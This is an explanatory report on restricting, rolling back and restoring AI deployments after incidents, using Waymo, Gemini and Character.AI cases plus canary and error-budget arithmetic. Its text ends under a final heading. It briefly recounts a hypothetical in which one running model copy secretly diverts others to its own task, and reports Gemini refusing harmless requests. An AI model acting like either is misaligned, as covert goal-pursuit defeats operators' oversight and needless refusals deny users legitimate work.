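# Narrowing an AI system's deployment after incidents and deciding when to restore it

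## Deployment scope and the ways to narrow it

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, ordered the robotaxi company Waymo off the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo's ride service continued on city streets.

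When an AI system fails in use, somebody has to decide how much of its work it may keep doing while engineers look for the cause. Most of the practical choices lie between leaving the system alone and switching it off, and they involve narrowing its deployment scope. Deployment scope is everything that the operator and the regulators allow a deployed system to do: its tasks, the places and conditions in which it works, its users, its volume of use, its tools, and the degree of human supervision over it. It also includes the software version, since permission to do a task is in practice permission for a particular version to do it.

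The table gives an everyday example of each dimension for a driverless car, a chatbot and a software agent (a program in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or editing code).

| Dimension | Driverless car | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task or feature | Carries passengers but no parcels | Answers questions but makes no images | Fixes bugs but releases no code |
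| Place and conditions | City streets in dry weather | One bank's app, in one country | A test copy of a database |
| Users | Company staff, before the public | Adults with a verified account | One engineering team |
| Volume | 200 cars on the road at once | 50 messages per user per hour | 20 actions per task |
| Tools | A live traffic feed for choosing routes | Web search | An e-mail account and a payment card |
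| Supervision | A specialist sits behind the wheel | A nurse reads each answer before the patient does | A person approves each purchase |
| Software version | June's driving software | This month's model with a revised prompt | Last week's model and instructions |

Supervision is easy to overlook because it can change while the task and the place stay the same. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that after the November order Waymo still planned to test on highways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) described the order as covering both testing and ordinary operation. Both accounts can be correct if the order covers only testing without a driver, and the DMV's statement, which refers to "driverless freeway operations", suggests that it does. If so, the same car may use the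 same road with the same software, as long as someone in it is ready to take over.

A driverless car's operational design domain is the roads, speeds, weather, hours and areas in which it is designed and permitted to drive itself. The legal definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* mentions only the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", not those in which it is permitted to. After an incident, a car can lose permission to drive in conditions it was designed for. Waymo had designed its cars to drive on freeways, and the order withdrew permission for that without changing the design.

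### The taxonomy of O'Brien, Ee and Williams

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five groups of restrictions that a developer can impose on a language model once it is in use. They wrote the list with catastrophic risks in mind, but most of the entries would work just as well for an embarrassing failure.

- User-based restrictions. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an allowlist of approved customers. With an allowlist in place it can cut off everyone else and leave, say, an emergency service connected.
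- Access frequency limits. The developer caps the prompts that users may send in a given time, the calls that the model may make to outside software, the number of end users, or the number of applications that other companies build on the model.
- Capability or feature restrictions. The developer can shorten the context window (the amount of text that the model can take into account at once), reset sessions after a set number of prompts, withdraw fine-tuning (further training by customers), filter dangerous outputs, or try to train a dangerous skill out of the model. Limits on autonomy also sit here: the model may answer questions, for instance, but may not execute tasks or set itself new sub-goals.
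- Use case restrictions. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions built for one purpose, or cuts the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown. The developer pulls the model from the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves.

The paper expects developers to combine these measures, and it doesn't claim that every one does what its name suggests. For example, it notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying skill. User-based limits also have a weakness, because a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily but may know nothing about the people who use those customers' products.

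One of their invented scenarios shows how a setting in one group can control something in another. A company raises the hourly cap on prompts. Users had already built agents that prompt the model in a loop, but the old cap stopped them several minutes into each hour, so hardly anyone relied on them. The higher cap makes the agents practical, and they spread widely. Some then run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and others go after trade secrets in chip-making. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, then lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding tracking. The company had formally changed only the volume of use, but the old cap had also limited autonomy, which nobody at the company seems to have known.

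In a second scenario, attackers find ways past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers restricting the model to an allowlist of approved customers, but removes it altogether because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue from there.

The taxonomy has some gaps compared with the table above. It has no group for physical place or weather, which is understandable for software used over the internet. It covers human supervision only indirectly, through the limits on autonomy. It also has no separate group for going back to an earlier version. That option appears under shutdown, in a remark that a developer may have to pull older versions too if it can't tell whether they share the fault. Rules for cars fill some of these gaps. California's regulator can limit fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions, according to California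 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The taxonomy covers models that a developer serves through an interface, where each request arrives at computers the developer controls and the developer can refuse it. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run a private copy that the developer's blocklists, caps and filters don't affect. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models, calling their restrictions "largely unenforceable" on them. The developer can still stop hosting its own copy but can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

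Control over the running copies also matters for cars. Waymo owns every vehicle affected by its June 2026 software recall, so it could install the remedy itself, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A manufacturer that had sold its cars might have had to wait for some owners to accept an update.

### Restriction, suspension, revocation, rollback and recall

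News reports use these words loosely. Waymo kept its permit under the November order, but several headlines called the order a ban, which could suggest that the company had lost its permit. The order was a restriction, which is a partial cut in scope that leaves the system running. The first four groups in the taxonomy of O'Brien and colleagues are all restrictions in this sense.

A suspension withdraws the whole permission or service for a time. A revocation ends the permission, and only an authority that grants permissions can do that. An operator's closest equivalent is to surrender its permit or retire the product. The robotaxi company Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. A revocation need not be final in California, because the state's deployment rules require the California DMV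 to lift even a revocation once the manufacturer has satisfied it that the deficiencies are gone. Suspension and revocation therefore differ there more in the permit's legal status in the meantime than in how the manufacturer gets it back.

Software companies sometimes withdraw a product within days of launch. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models that many other products rely on. This seems right, because a partial restriction becomes more attractive when a full stop would be more disruptive.

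A version rollback replaces the running model, prompt or software with an earlier one. It can leave the rest of the deployment's scope unchanged. For example, a self-driving car might drive the same streets at the same hours with last month's software. A rollback therefore suits a fault introduced by an update, but doesn't help with one that the earlier version already had.

A software recall usually replaces an old version with a new one, but it often also includes a restriction that protects people until the repair exists. In American car law, a recall begins when a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA. The manufacturer must then provide a remedy, but it doesn't necessarily have to take any cars off the road. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone" and keep driving at speed (NHTSA,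 2026). Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed, so it changed the scope of operation in the meantime. It began installing new software on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had it. In another recall that year, the temporary measure was tighter weather limits and new maps, which all the affected vehicles had received by April 20 (NHTSA, 2026).

"Recall" also has another meaning in AI policy. O'Brien and colleagues refer to a 2023 Senate hearing at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed how to "recall" dangerous models, meaning take them off the market. A statement that a company has recalled its AI system could therefore have either meaning.

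A single fault can trigger several of these measures at once. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the freeway order, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control.

### The operator's decision and the regulator's order

In November, Waymo also cut its freeway driving in its other markets, where no regulator had told it to. Passengers would have noticed the same change in and outside California. Waymo can return to freeways outside California when its own staff are satisfied, but in California it must first give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

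An operator can usually act before a regulator does, because it has the logs and can act on a suspicion. Waymo had already restricted its freeway driving in May, "voluntarily" by its own account in Quartz (2026), and had itself told state and federal regulators about the problem. A regulator needs legal grounds. To act immediately, the DMV had to find an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the DMV limits or stops operations before an investigation can finish. The DMV's order also applies only within the state.

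O'Brien and colleagues list reputational damage, lost money, legal exposure and the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor among the reasons a developer might hesitate to restrict a deployed system. Their framework leaves the decision to the developer, but they suggest regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to make it easier to choose a shutdown despite these drawbacks. It can also be hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary a pause is, since a company that expects to be ordered to pause has good reason to act first.

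### What a cut changes

The harm to expect from a system over some period is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, sessions, actions or users. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, for example per million miles. Severity is the average harm per incident, measured in money, injuries or another suitable unit. If a system works in several settings, the harm in each has to be calculated separately and then added up, because the rate and severity may differ a good deal between them.

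A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a fleet drives 900,000 miles a week on city streets, with 3 incidents per million miles at an average cost of $10,000 each. It also drives 100,000 miles a week on freeways, with 1 incident per million miles at an average cost of $100,000 each. The expected harm is $27,000 a week on the streets and $10,000 on the freeways, or $37,000 in all. If a regulator closes the freeways to the fleet and every trip moves to the streets without getting longer, the expected harm falls to $30,000 a week. But even though the software hasn't changed, the expected number of incidents rises from 2.8 to 3 a week, and so does the fleet's headline statistic, its overall rate per million miles.

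A cut can act on any of the three factors. Closing a road type removes exposure there, putting a specialist behind the wheel should lower the incident rate, and a lower top speed or a spending limit reduces severity. The factor a cut acts on determines what its results can show. If incidents fall because the car drives fewer miles, the fall is not evidence that the car drives better.

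## Preparing a rollback before release

An operator can narrow a system quickly only if someone has already built the means to do it. Without a working copy of an earlier version, or a switch for the failing feature, the operator can only leave the system on or turn it off. Software companies learned to prepare these tools because so many of their failures come from their own changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google's reliability engineers, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes to the service.

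### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout releases a change to a growing share of use, with a check before each increase. Engineers call the first small stage a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect gas. The procedure in *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's reliability workbook, can be summarized in five steps.

1. Send a small share of the traffic to the new version. The rest stays on the old version and serves as the control.
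2. Compare the two versions over the same period, on a few measures chosen in advance.
3. Wait until the canary has handled a representative sample of requests, including those of busy hours.
4. Stop automatically if the canary's error rate departs too far from the control's. The system pauses the rollout, sends the traffic back to the old version or calls an engineer.
5. If the rates are similar, raise the share and repeat the comparison.

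A fault in a new version can be hard to see when its errors are counted together with the old version's. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service would be about 1%, which might pass for ordinary noise. Only separate figures for the two versions make the fault obvious. Comparing the new version's results this week with the old version's last week is a poor substitute for measuring both at the same time, because people use a service differently on different days, such as a Sunday and a Monday.

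How long a canary should run depends on the volume and variety of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at three in the morning, when traffic is usually light, can miss them. Google adds that for slow jobs such as video encoding, the canary should last at least as long as one complete job. The same should hold for a software agent that spends a day on a single task.

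The stop rule needs to be strict enough to catch bad releases, but if it is too strict, it also halts good ones, and operators begin to ignore or disable it. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they track problems that users would notice. The first stage can rely on crude measures, such as crashes and failed requests, and later stages can add subtler ones. O'Brien and colleagues would also set a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown.

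A team can also try a new version before any user depends on it by running it in shadow mode. The team gives the new version a copy of the real inputs and records its outputs without acting on them. This works less well for conversations because users reply to what the old version wrote. From the second message on, the inputs may not match what users would have written to the new version.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. This is a company's estimate about its own product, and even if it is right, three quarters of the incidents would still occur.

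### What a canary can detect

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million sessions a day and 1% of them go to the canary. The canary then sees n = 100,000 sessions a day. If a fault strikes a fraction p of sessions, independently of one another, then

expected cases in the canary = n × p

chance of seeing no case at all = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

| Fault occurs in | Expected cases per day in the canary | Chance of no case that day | Expected cases per day after full release |
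|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10,000 sessions | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 of 100,000 sessions | 1 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 of 1,000,000 sessions | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |

A team that watches the canary for a day will almost certainly see the most common of these faults but will probably miss the rarest, which will then occur about ten times a day after the full release. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once, the team needs about 3 million canary sessions. That takes 30 days if the canary gets 1% of sessions, or 3 days if it gets 10%.

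Either way, about three sessions on average will have gone wrong by then. The advantage of a smaller share is that fewer people encounter the fault while the engineers are still reacting. If they need six hours to notice a problem and reverse the release, a full release handles 2.5 million sessions in that time, and a 1% canary handles 25,000.

Faults also have to stand out from the problems the old version already has. Suppose users make a certain complaint in 1 of 10,000 sessions with the old version, and the new version doubles that rate. A canary with 100,000 sessions a day will then receive about 20 complaints a day instead of 10. A rule that stops the rollout at 20 complaints in a day would halt a harmless release on about one day in 290, which is tolerable, but it would have only a slightly better than even chance of catching the bad release on the first day.

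Detecting failures with a canary is much harder for cars. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 freeway miles a week and has one freeway incident per million miles. If 5% of the fleet gets new software, those cars cover 5,000 miles a week and can expect one incident every 200 weeks. A canary is practically useless for detecting failures this rare, so the operator has to count something more frequent, such as hard braking.

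This arithmetic assumes that somebody recognises each case as a fault. If only one affected user in twenty complains, ten cases a day produce a complaint every other day. If nobody complains and no measure covers the fault, the team will record zero cases, however large the share and however long the wait. Google's preferred measures for a simple web service are response codes and response times, which would not reveal that a chatbot was recommending the wrong dose of a drug, because it would still answer promptly and without a technical error. An update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering passed its pre-release checks in 2025.

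Whoever sets a shutdown threshold based on user reports has to know what share of the outputs people see. In a third scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins to answer about 15% of requests with unrelated material because one running copy is secretly using the others for its own task. People see only about a tenth of those answers, since software consumes the rest. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. If that means 3% of all answers, the rule can't fire at first, because at most 1.5% of answers are both wrong and seen by a person. It fires about an hour later, when the fault reaches 30% of requests.

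### Error budgets

A canary tests one release, while an error budget covers the whole service over several weeks and determines whether the team may release anything. The team first sets a target, called a service level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 1,000 failures for a service that receives a million requests in four weeks.

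Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks halts all changes, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must also write a review with at least one top-priority action against the root cause. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires the organisation to have committed to such a policy in writing.

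An operator of an AI system could directly copy the policy's practice of setting the condition for restarting before an outage happens. The condition is weaker than it seems, though, because the four-week window moves. Suppose a bad release causes 1,200 failures on March 1 and nothing else fails afterwards. On March 29 the bad day drops out of the window, and releases may resume even if nobody has repaired anything. The review should prevent this, but the policy doesn't make releases wait for it. Google Cloud describes another of the company's schemes, in which engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. After a dangerous failure, it would be sensible to require both a recovered budget and a known cause before releases resume.

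An ordinary error budget counts all failures equally. A thousand needless refusals from a chatbot might be acceptable, but a thousand answers that encourage self-harm would not be, so serious failures need a separate and much smaller budget.

If developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) considers a series of broken releases "almost inevitable" when shipping resumes. Google usually addresses this by releasing small, self-contained changes. That is harder with a retrained model, since retraining can alter many behaviours at once.

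### What must exist before the release

Six things need to be in place by the time a version reaches users.

- An earlier version that still runs. The operator keeps the old model with the prompt, filters and settings that went with it, and practises switching back. Google describes an arrangement with two complete copies of a service, one working and one on standby, in which going back only means redirecting the traffic. It takes twice the machines. The old version is no help, though, if it has the same fault.
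- Switches for single features and groups of users. An allowlist of critical customers is of most use if the developer drew it up in advance. In the scenario with the hourly prompt cap, the company has to contact safety-critical customers who weren't on its list and discuss what else they could use.
- Logs that tie each incident to a version and a condition. For a chatbot this means recording the model, the prompt and the active tools, and for a car the software release, the type of road and the weather. Without such records nobody can tell which part of the scope to cut.
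- Named people with authority to cut. When the third scenario comes to a head at five in the morning, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the night team shuts the model down because the written plan allows it. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Toyota's "andon cord", which lets any worker on the production line stop it. They leave it to each company to divide the authority.
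- A fallback for dependent users, which could be an older model, conventional software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one where an interruption could cause serious harm. They add that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit the use of AI in the first place than to rely on a fallback.
- Restoration criteria, the conditions that must be met before lost scope is given back. O'Brien and colleagues call for a process for authorising redeployment, with extensive testing and ideally outside auditors, but they don't specify what results would be good enough. They also suggest exceptions in contracts that guarantee a service's availability, so that penalties don't push a developer to switch a dangerous model back on.

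People who write the restoration criteria after a deployment has been narrowed will already want to restore it, because each day of reduced use costs money and customers are complaining. Yet companies will be most tempted to put off this part of the preparation, because nobody can foresee every fault. A reasonable compromise is to settle before release who decides, what they measure and how much use they must observe, and to add a test for the particular fault once engineers understand it.

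The more a software agent is allowed to do, the more thorough the rollback preparation should be. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run networks and cloud services. It proposes a written contract for each level of autonomy, listing the permitted tools, the required evidence, and the duties for rollout and rollback. This method is untested. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose problems, but much less for agents that change configurations, which are the most likely to need a rollback.

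### What frontier developers have committed to

The companies that build the most capable general models publish policies on severe risks. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight contained conditions for halting deployment plans: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. These conditions apply when dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready, which is different from withdrawing a model after an incident. METR had no category for conditions for resuming deployment, so its count doesn't show whether any of the eight policies includes them. The count also predates newer versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, which a later edition of the report lists.

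Anthropic once stated a condition for restoring a withdrawn model, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from May 2025. If a model needed stricter safeguards than the company could yet provide, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model for a risky subject. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one. It could redeploy the original once it could meet its stricter deployment standard.

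That standard required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to repair breaches promptly and state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had met the standard. This was a criterion for restoring deployment, although it set no numerical pass mark and covered catastrophic misuse, not incidents in general. Anthropic also promised to hold emergency exercises, including some in which it would have to restrict access.

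Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the clauses on withdrawing and redeploying a model. Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that overall risk depends on all developers, and that if a careful one pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the older text had seemed to be a binding promise to pause, even though Anthropic could always revise it. The argument about competitors applies mainly to long pauses in development. It seems much weaker against withdrawing one faulty model for a few weeks while the previous model replaces it.

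Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. It makes a firmer promise in one case, when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. The company will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the delay could end for a reason unrelated to the model's safety. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that the company can also pause whenever it sees fit. The main text of version 3.4 names the people who approve deployments but gives no condition for bringing back a model withdrawn after an incident.

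Such a condition could still appear in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework under SB 53, a California law on transparency about catastrophic risks. The framework covers how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). A business that depends on one of these models would benefit from asking its supplier for the condition in writing.

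## Choosing what to restrict after an incident

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted its whole driverless fleet the same day, and four days later its Safety Board decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo submitted that report with the field for the cause left blank.

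After an incident, most operators will have to choose a restriction within hours, but their engineers may need weeks to explain what went wrong.

### The first decisions, in order

Tech Policy Press (2024) summarised a four-stage plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover. Under this plan, teams rank incidents by impact and urgency, then choose from the same groups of restrictions that O'Brien and colleagues list. The plan leaves how to choose largely to each developer's own playbook.

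1. Save the evidence. A software update overwrites the version that failed, and many systems delete recordings on a schedule. Besides its routine logs, the operator needs a car's sensor data and map, or a chatbot's filter settings and the whole conversation, because the same model may answer the same question differently on a second try. If people are in danger, one employee can save all this while another makes the cut.
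2. Judge the severity and the chance of recurrence. The severity that counts is what the same failure could plausibly do next time. Floodwater swept the empty San Antonio car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and the next car might have had a passenger in it. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 cars in the recall had the defect. One person's misjudgement of a flooded road doesn't make other drivers likelier to repeat it, but a fault in shared software can recur in any car that meets the same conditions.
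3. Choose the dimension to cut. Ideally the failures fall on one side of the line and most of the safe use falls on the other. The operator must also be able to tell which side a trip or request is on before it does any harm.
4. Choose the size of the cut, meaning how far it should reach beyond the failures seen so far. This depends on how confident the engineers are about the cause and how much damage a wrong guess would do.
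5. Set a review date. On that day, named people look at what the engineers have learned and decide whether to keep, widen or narrow the restriction. A review date doesn't promise a reopening. If nobody has learned anything, the restriction stays and they set another date.

### How wide to cut while the cause is unknown

After a single failure, engineers can't yet tell which circumstances mattered. It might have been the rain, the speed, the road or last week's update. A narrow restriction depends on guessing the right one, which is the main reason to start with a broad restriction. Waymo did this in May 2026 when, as it told NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes of its trouble in construction zones.

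Some simple arithmetic shows when the bet is worth making. Suppose a wide cut would certainly stop the fault, while a narrow one would stop it only if the engineers have guessed the cause correctly. Then

weekly cost of the narrow cut = N + (1 − q) × H

weekly cost of the wide cut = W

The narrow cut is better if (1 − q) × H is smaller than W − N, where q is the probability that the guess is right and H is the weekly harm the fault would do if the narrow cut missed it. N and W are the weekly losses from reduced use under the narrow and wide cuts.

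In a hypothetical case, the fault does $50,000 of harm a week if the restriction misses it (H), a narrow cut costs $5,000 a week (N) and a wide cut costs $30,000 (W). If the engineers are 60% sure of the cause, the narrow cut has an expected cost of $25,000 a week, which is less than the wide cut's $30,000. Below 50%, the wide cut is cheaper. If the fault could do ten times as much harm, the narrow cut makes sense only when the engineers are more than 95% sure, and few could honestly say so on the first day. As the investigation raises their confidence (q), the wide cut becomes harder to justify, which is a reason to narrow it even before anyone has repaired the fault.

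W is easy to underestimate. It includes the rides or answers that people no longer get, but a long restriction also limits what the company can learn, because cars that stay in the garage whenever it rains don't collect data on driving in rain. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing in bad weather was the right short-term decision. Smith added that a robotaxi service must eventually work in such weather, and that Waymo needs data on it, which probably means a lot of driving or "supervised manual driving".

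A badly timed restriction can also strand people. In *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, Barmann (2026) describes a Waymo passenger who spent an hour and a half trying to cross San Francisco on November 18, 2026, when heavy rain flooded parts of the city. The car pulled over about ten times, and the passenger could no longer reach customer support. Another car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Waymo suspended the service only after these problems, but abruptly halting a whole fleet could easily cause more of them. It is better to refuse new trips first, finish current trips where that is safe, and have extra support staff ready.

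The next suspension was more orderly. Waymo announced on a Sunday that it would pause its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, ahead of a forecast storm, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported. Passengers had some time to make other plans, and few were probably riding at that hour.

When a service is restricted, its users may also switch to something riskier. On the morning of the November 18 flood, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stuck in their own cars, so a robotaxi customer who drives instead isn't necessarily safer. If robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than the drivers who would replace them, a long suspension over a rare fault could cause more injuries than it prevents. This depends on how many customers drive, take a train or stay at home. An operator that uses this argument to justify reopening should have figures on what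 its customers did instead.

### Conditions: Waymo's flood restrictions

After the April incident, Waymo suspended all service in San Antonio. Elsewhere it kept its cars running but used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, the company referred to periods of "intense rain" and to areas where flash floods might occur.

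The restrictions seemed to fit the defect well. On faster roads, the software might slow the car but not stop it when it detected a lane too flooded to cross. Closing dry roads would have achieved nothing, since they posed no such danger. But the restrictions were only a stopgap. In its May 11 reply, NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as not yet supplied and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

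The restrictions failed in Atlanta on May 20, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road during a storm and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. Several of the company's cars had trouble with water that day, and at least one was carrying a passenger. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the passenger told a local television station the car had hit a pool of water without slowing as much as expected.

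Waymo relied on National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations. In December 2025, for example, it paused its San Francisco service after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But in Atlanta, the stuck car had reached the water before the National Weather Service issued any alert about possible flash flooding. The restriction may have covered the right conditions, but it could not protect anyone until Waymo knew those conditions existed.

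Waymo then widened its restrictions from particular roads and hours to entire cities. Within days it had suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. Suspending service across a whole city meant Waymo no longer had to predict which streets would flood, but it also meant cancelling many trips on roads that would have stayed dry.

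In mid-May, Electrek (2026) expected Waymo's suspended San Antonio service to return that week, once the company had reviewed its flood monitoring. Passengers had to wait until September, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). By then Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain, improved its software's detection of floodwater, and driven its cars around the city without customers for a few weeks. Street service continued in other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, although the article states that Waymo pulled all 3,791 cars nationwide in May. That figure is the number of cars in the recall.

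Unlike the San Antonio car, the car in San Francisco in November stopped for the water, but it created a new problem by blocking the lane. Waymo had reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents. Running fewer cars reduced the exposure but presumably not the incident rate.

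### A feature: Gemini's images of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. About three weeks later, it stopped the feature from depicting people because users had complained about historically inaccurate pictures, but the feature could still generate other images.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google attributed the feature's errors to two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for a picture of football players, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

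A ban on historical scenes would have been a narrower response to the first cause. But to enforce it, the software would have had to recognise every request in which the historical or cultural setting mattered, which it had just proved bad at doing. It is probably much easier to check whether a picture should contain people. The pause suited the second cause poorly, because a feature that had wrongly refused to make some pictures of people now refused to make any. This did little damage because the feature was too new for many users to have come to depend on it.

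Raghavan also pointed out that the Gemini app is separate from Search and from the company's underlying models, including Imagen 2, on which Google had built the feature. If the fault came from Google's tuning of the app, Google had no reason to restrict other products that used Imagen 2 without that tuning. The judgement about recurrence should settle questions such as whether a fault comes from the tuning or the underlying model.

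Google first promised an improved version "soon", according to CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini*. Raghavan promised extensive testing but didn't give a date or say what results the tests had to reach. The pause lasted about six months. In late August 2024, Google began restoring the feature with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who used it in English. Google replaced the broad restriction with narrower ones aimed at particular risks, which still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of minors.

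### A group of users: minors on Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk with AI characters, including characters that other users have created. In October 2024, the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations with the chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, it announced a much wider restriction, which would remove open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, Fortune (2025) reported. The restriction took effect on that date, according to a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

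The two restrictions fit different theories of the cause. A filter is a good match if sexual content does the harm, but if the harm comes from a teenager's attachment to a character who is always available, only less conversation will help. In its statement, quoted by The American Bazaar, the company didn't commit to either theory. It referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology and how they should. The company faced several lawsuits by then, but these don't prove that the filter had failed, because they may concern conversations from before the filter existed.

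EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* called the cutoff a blanket approach, in contrast to the time or content limits that services such as YouTube and Roblox use. The cutoff also ended harmless conversations, perhaps including foreign language practice or a shared adventure story. But minors kept their accounts and could still make images and read their old chats, and the company planned new ways for them to create videos, stories and streams. Cutting the suspect activity while leaving minors some of the rest of the product was a sensible way to limit the loss.

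The company also phased in the cut. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. This may have spared attached users a sudden break, which could itself be harmful, but it also prolonged the exposure by almost four weeks.

A restriction on a group only works if the operator can tell who belongs to it. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimating model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Even a fairly accurate check can restrict many people by mistake. Suppose an app has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors, and its check catches 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. The app restricts 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults, while 100,000 minors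 keep their access. A quick way for adults to prove their age would let many of those wrongly restricted regain access, but they would give up some privacy.

### How a mismatch shows

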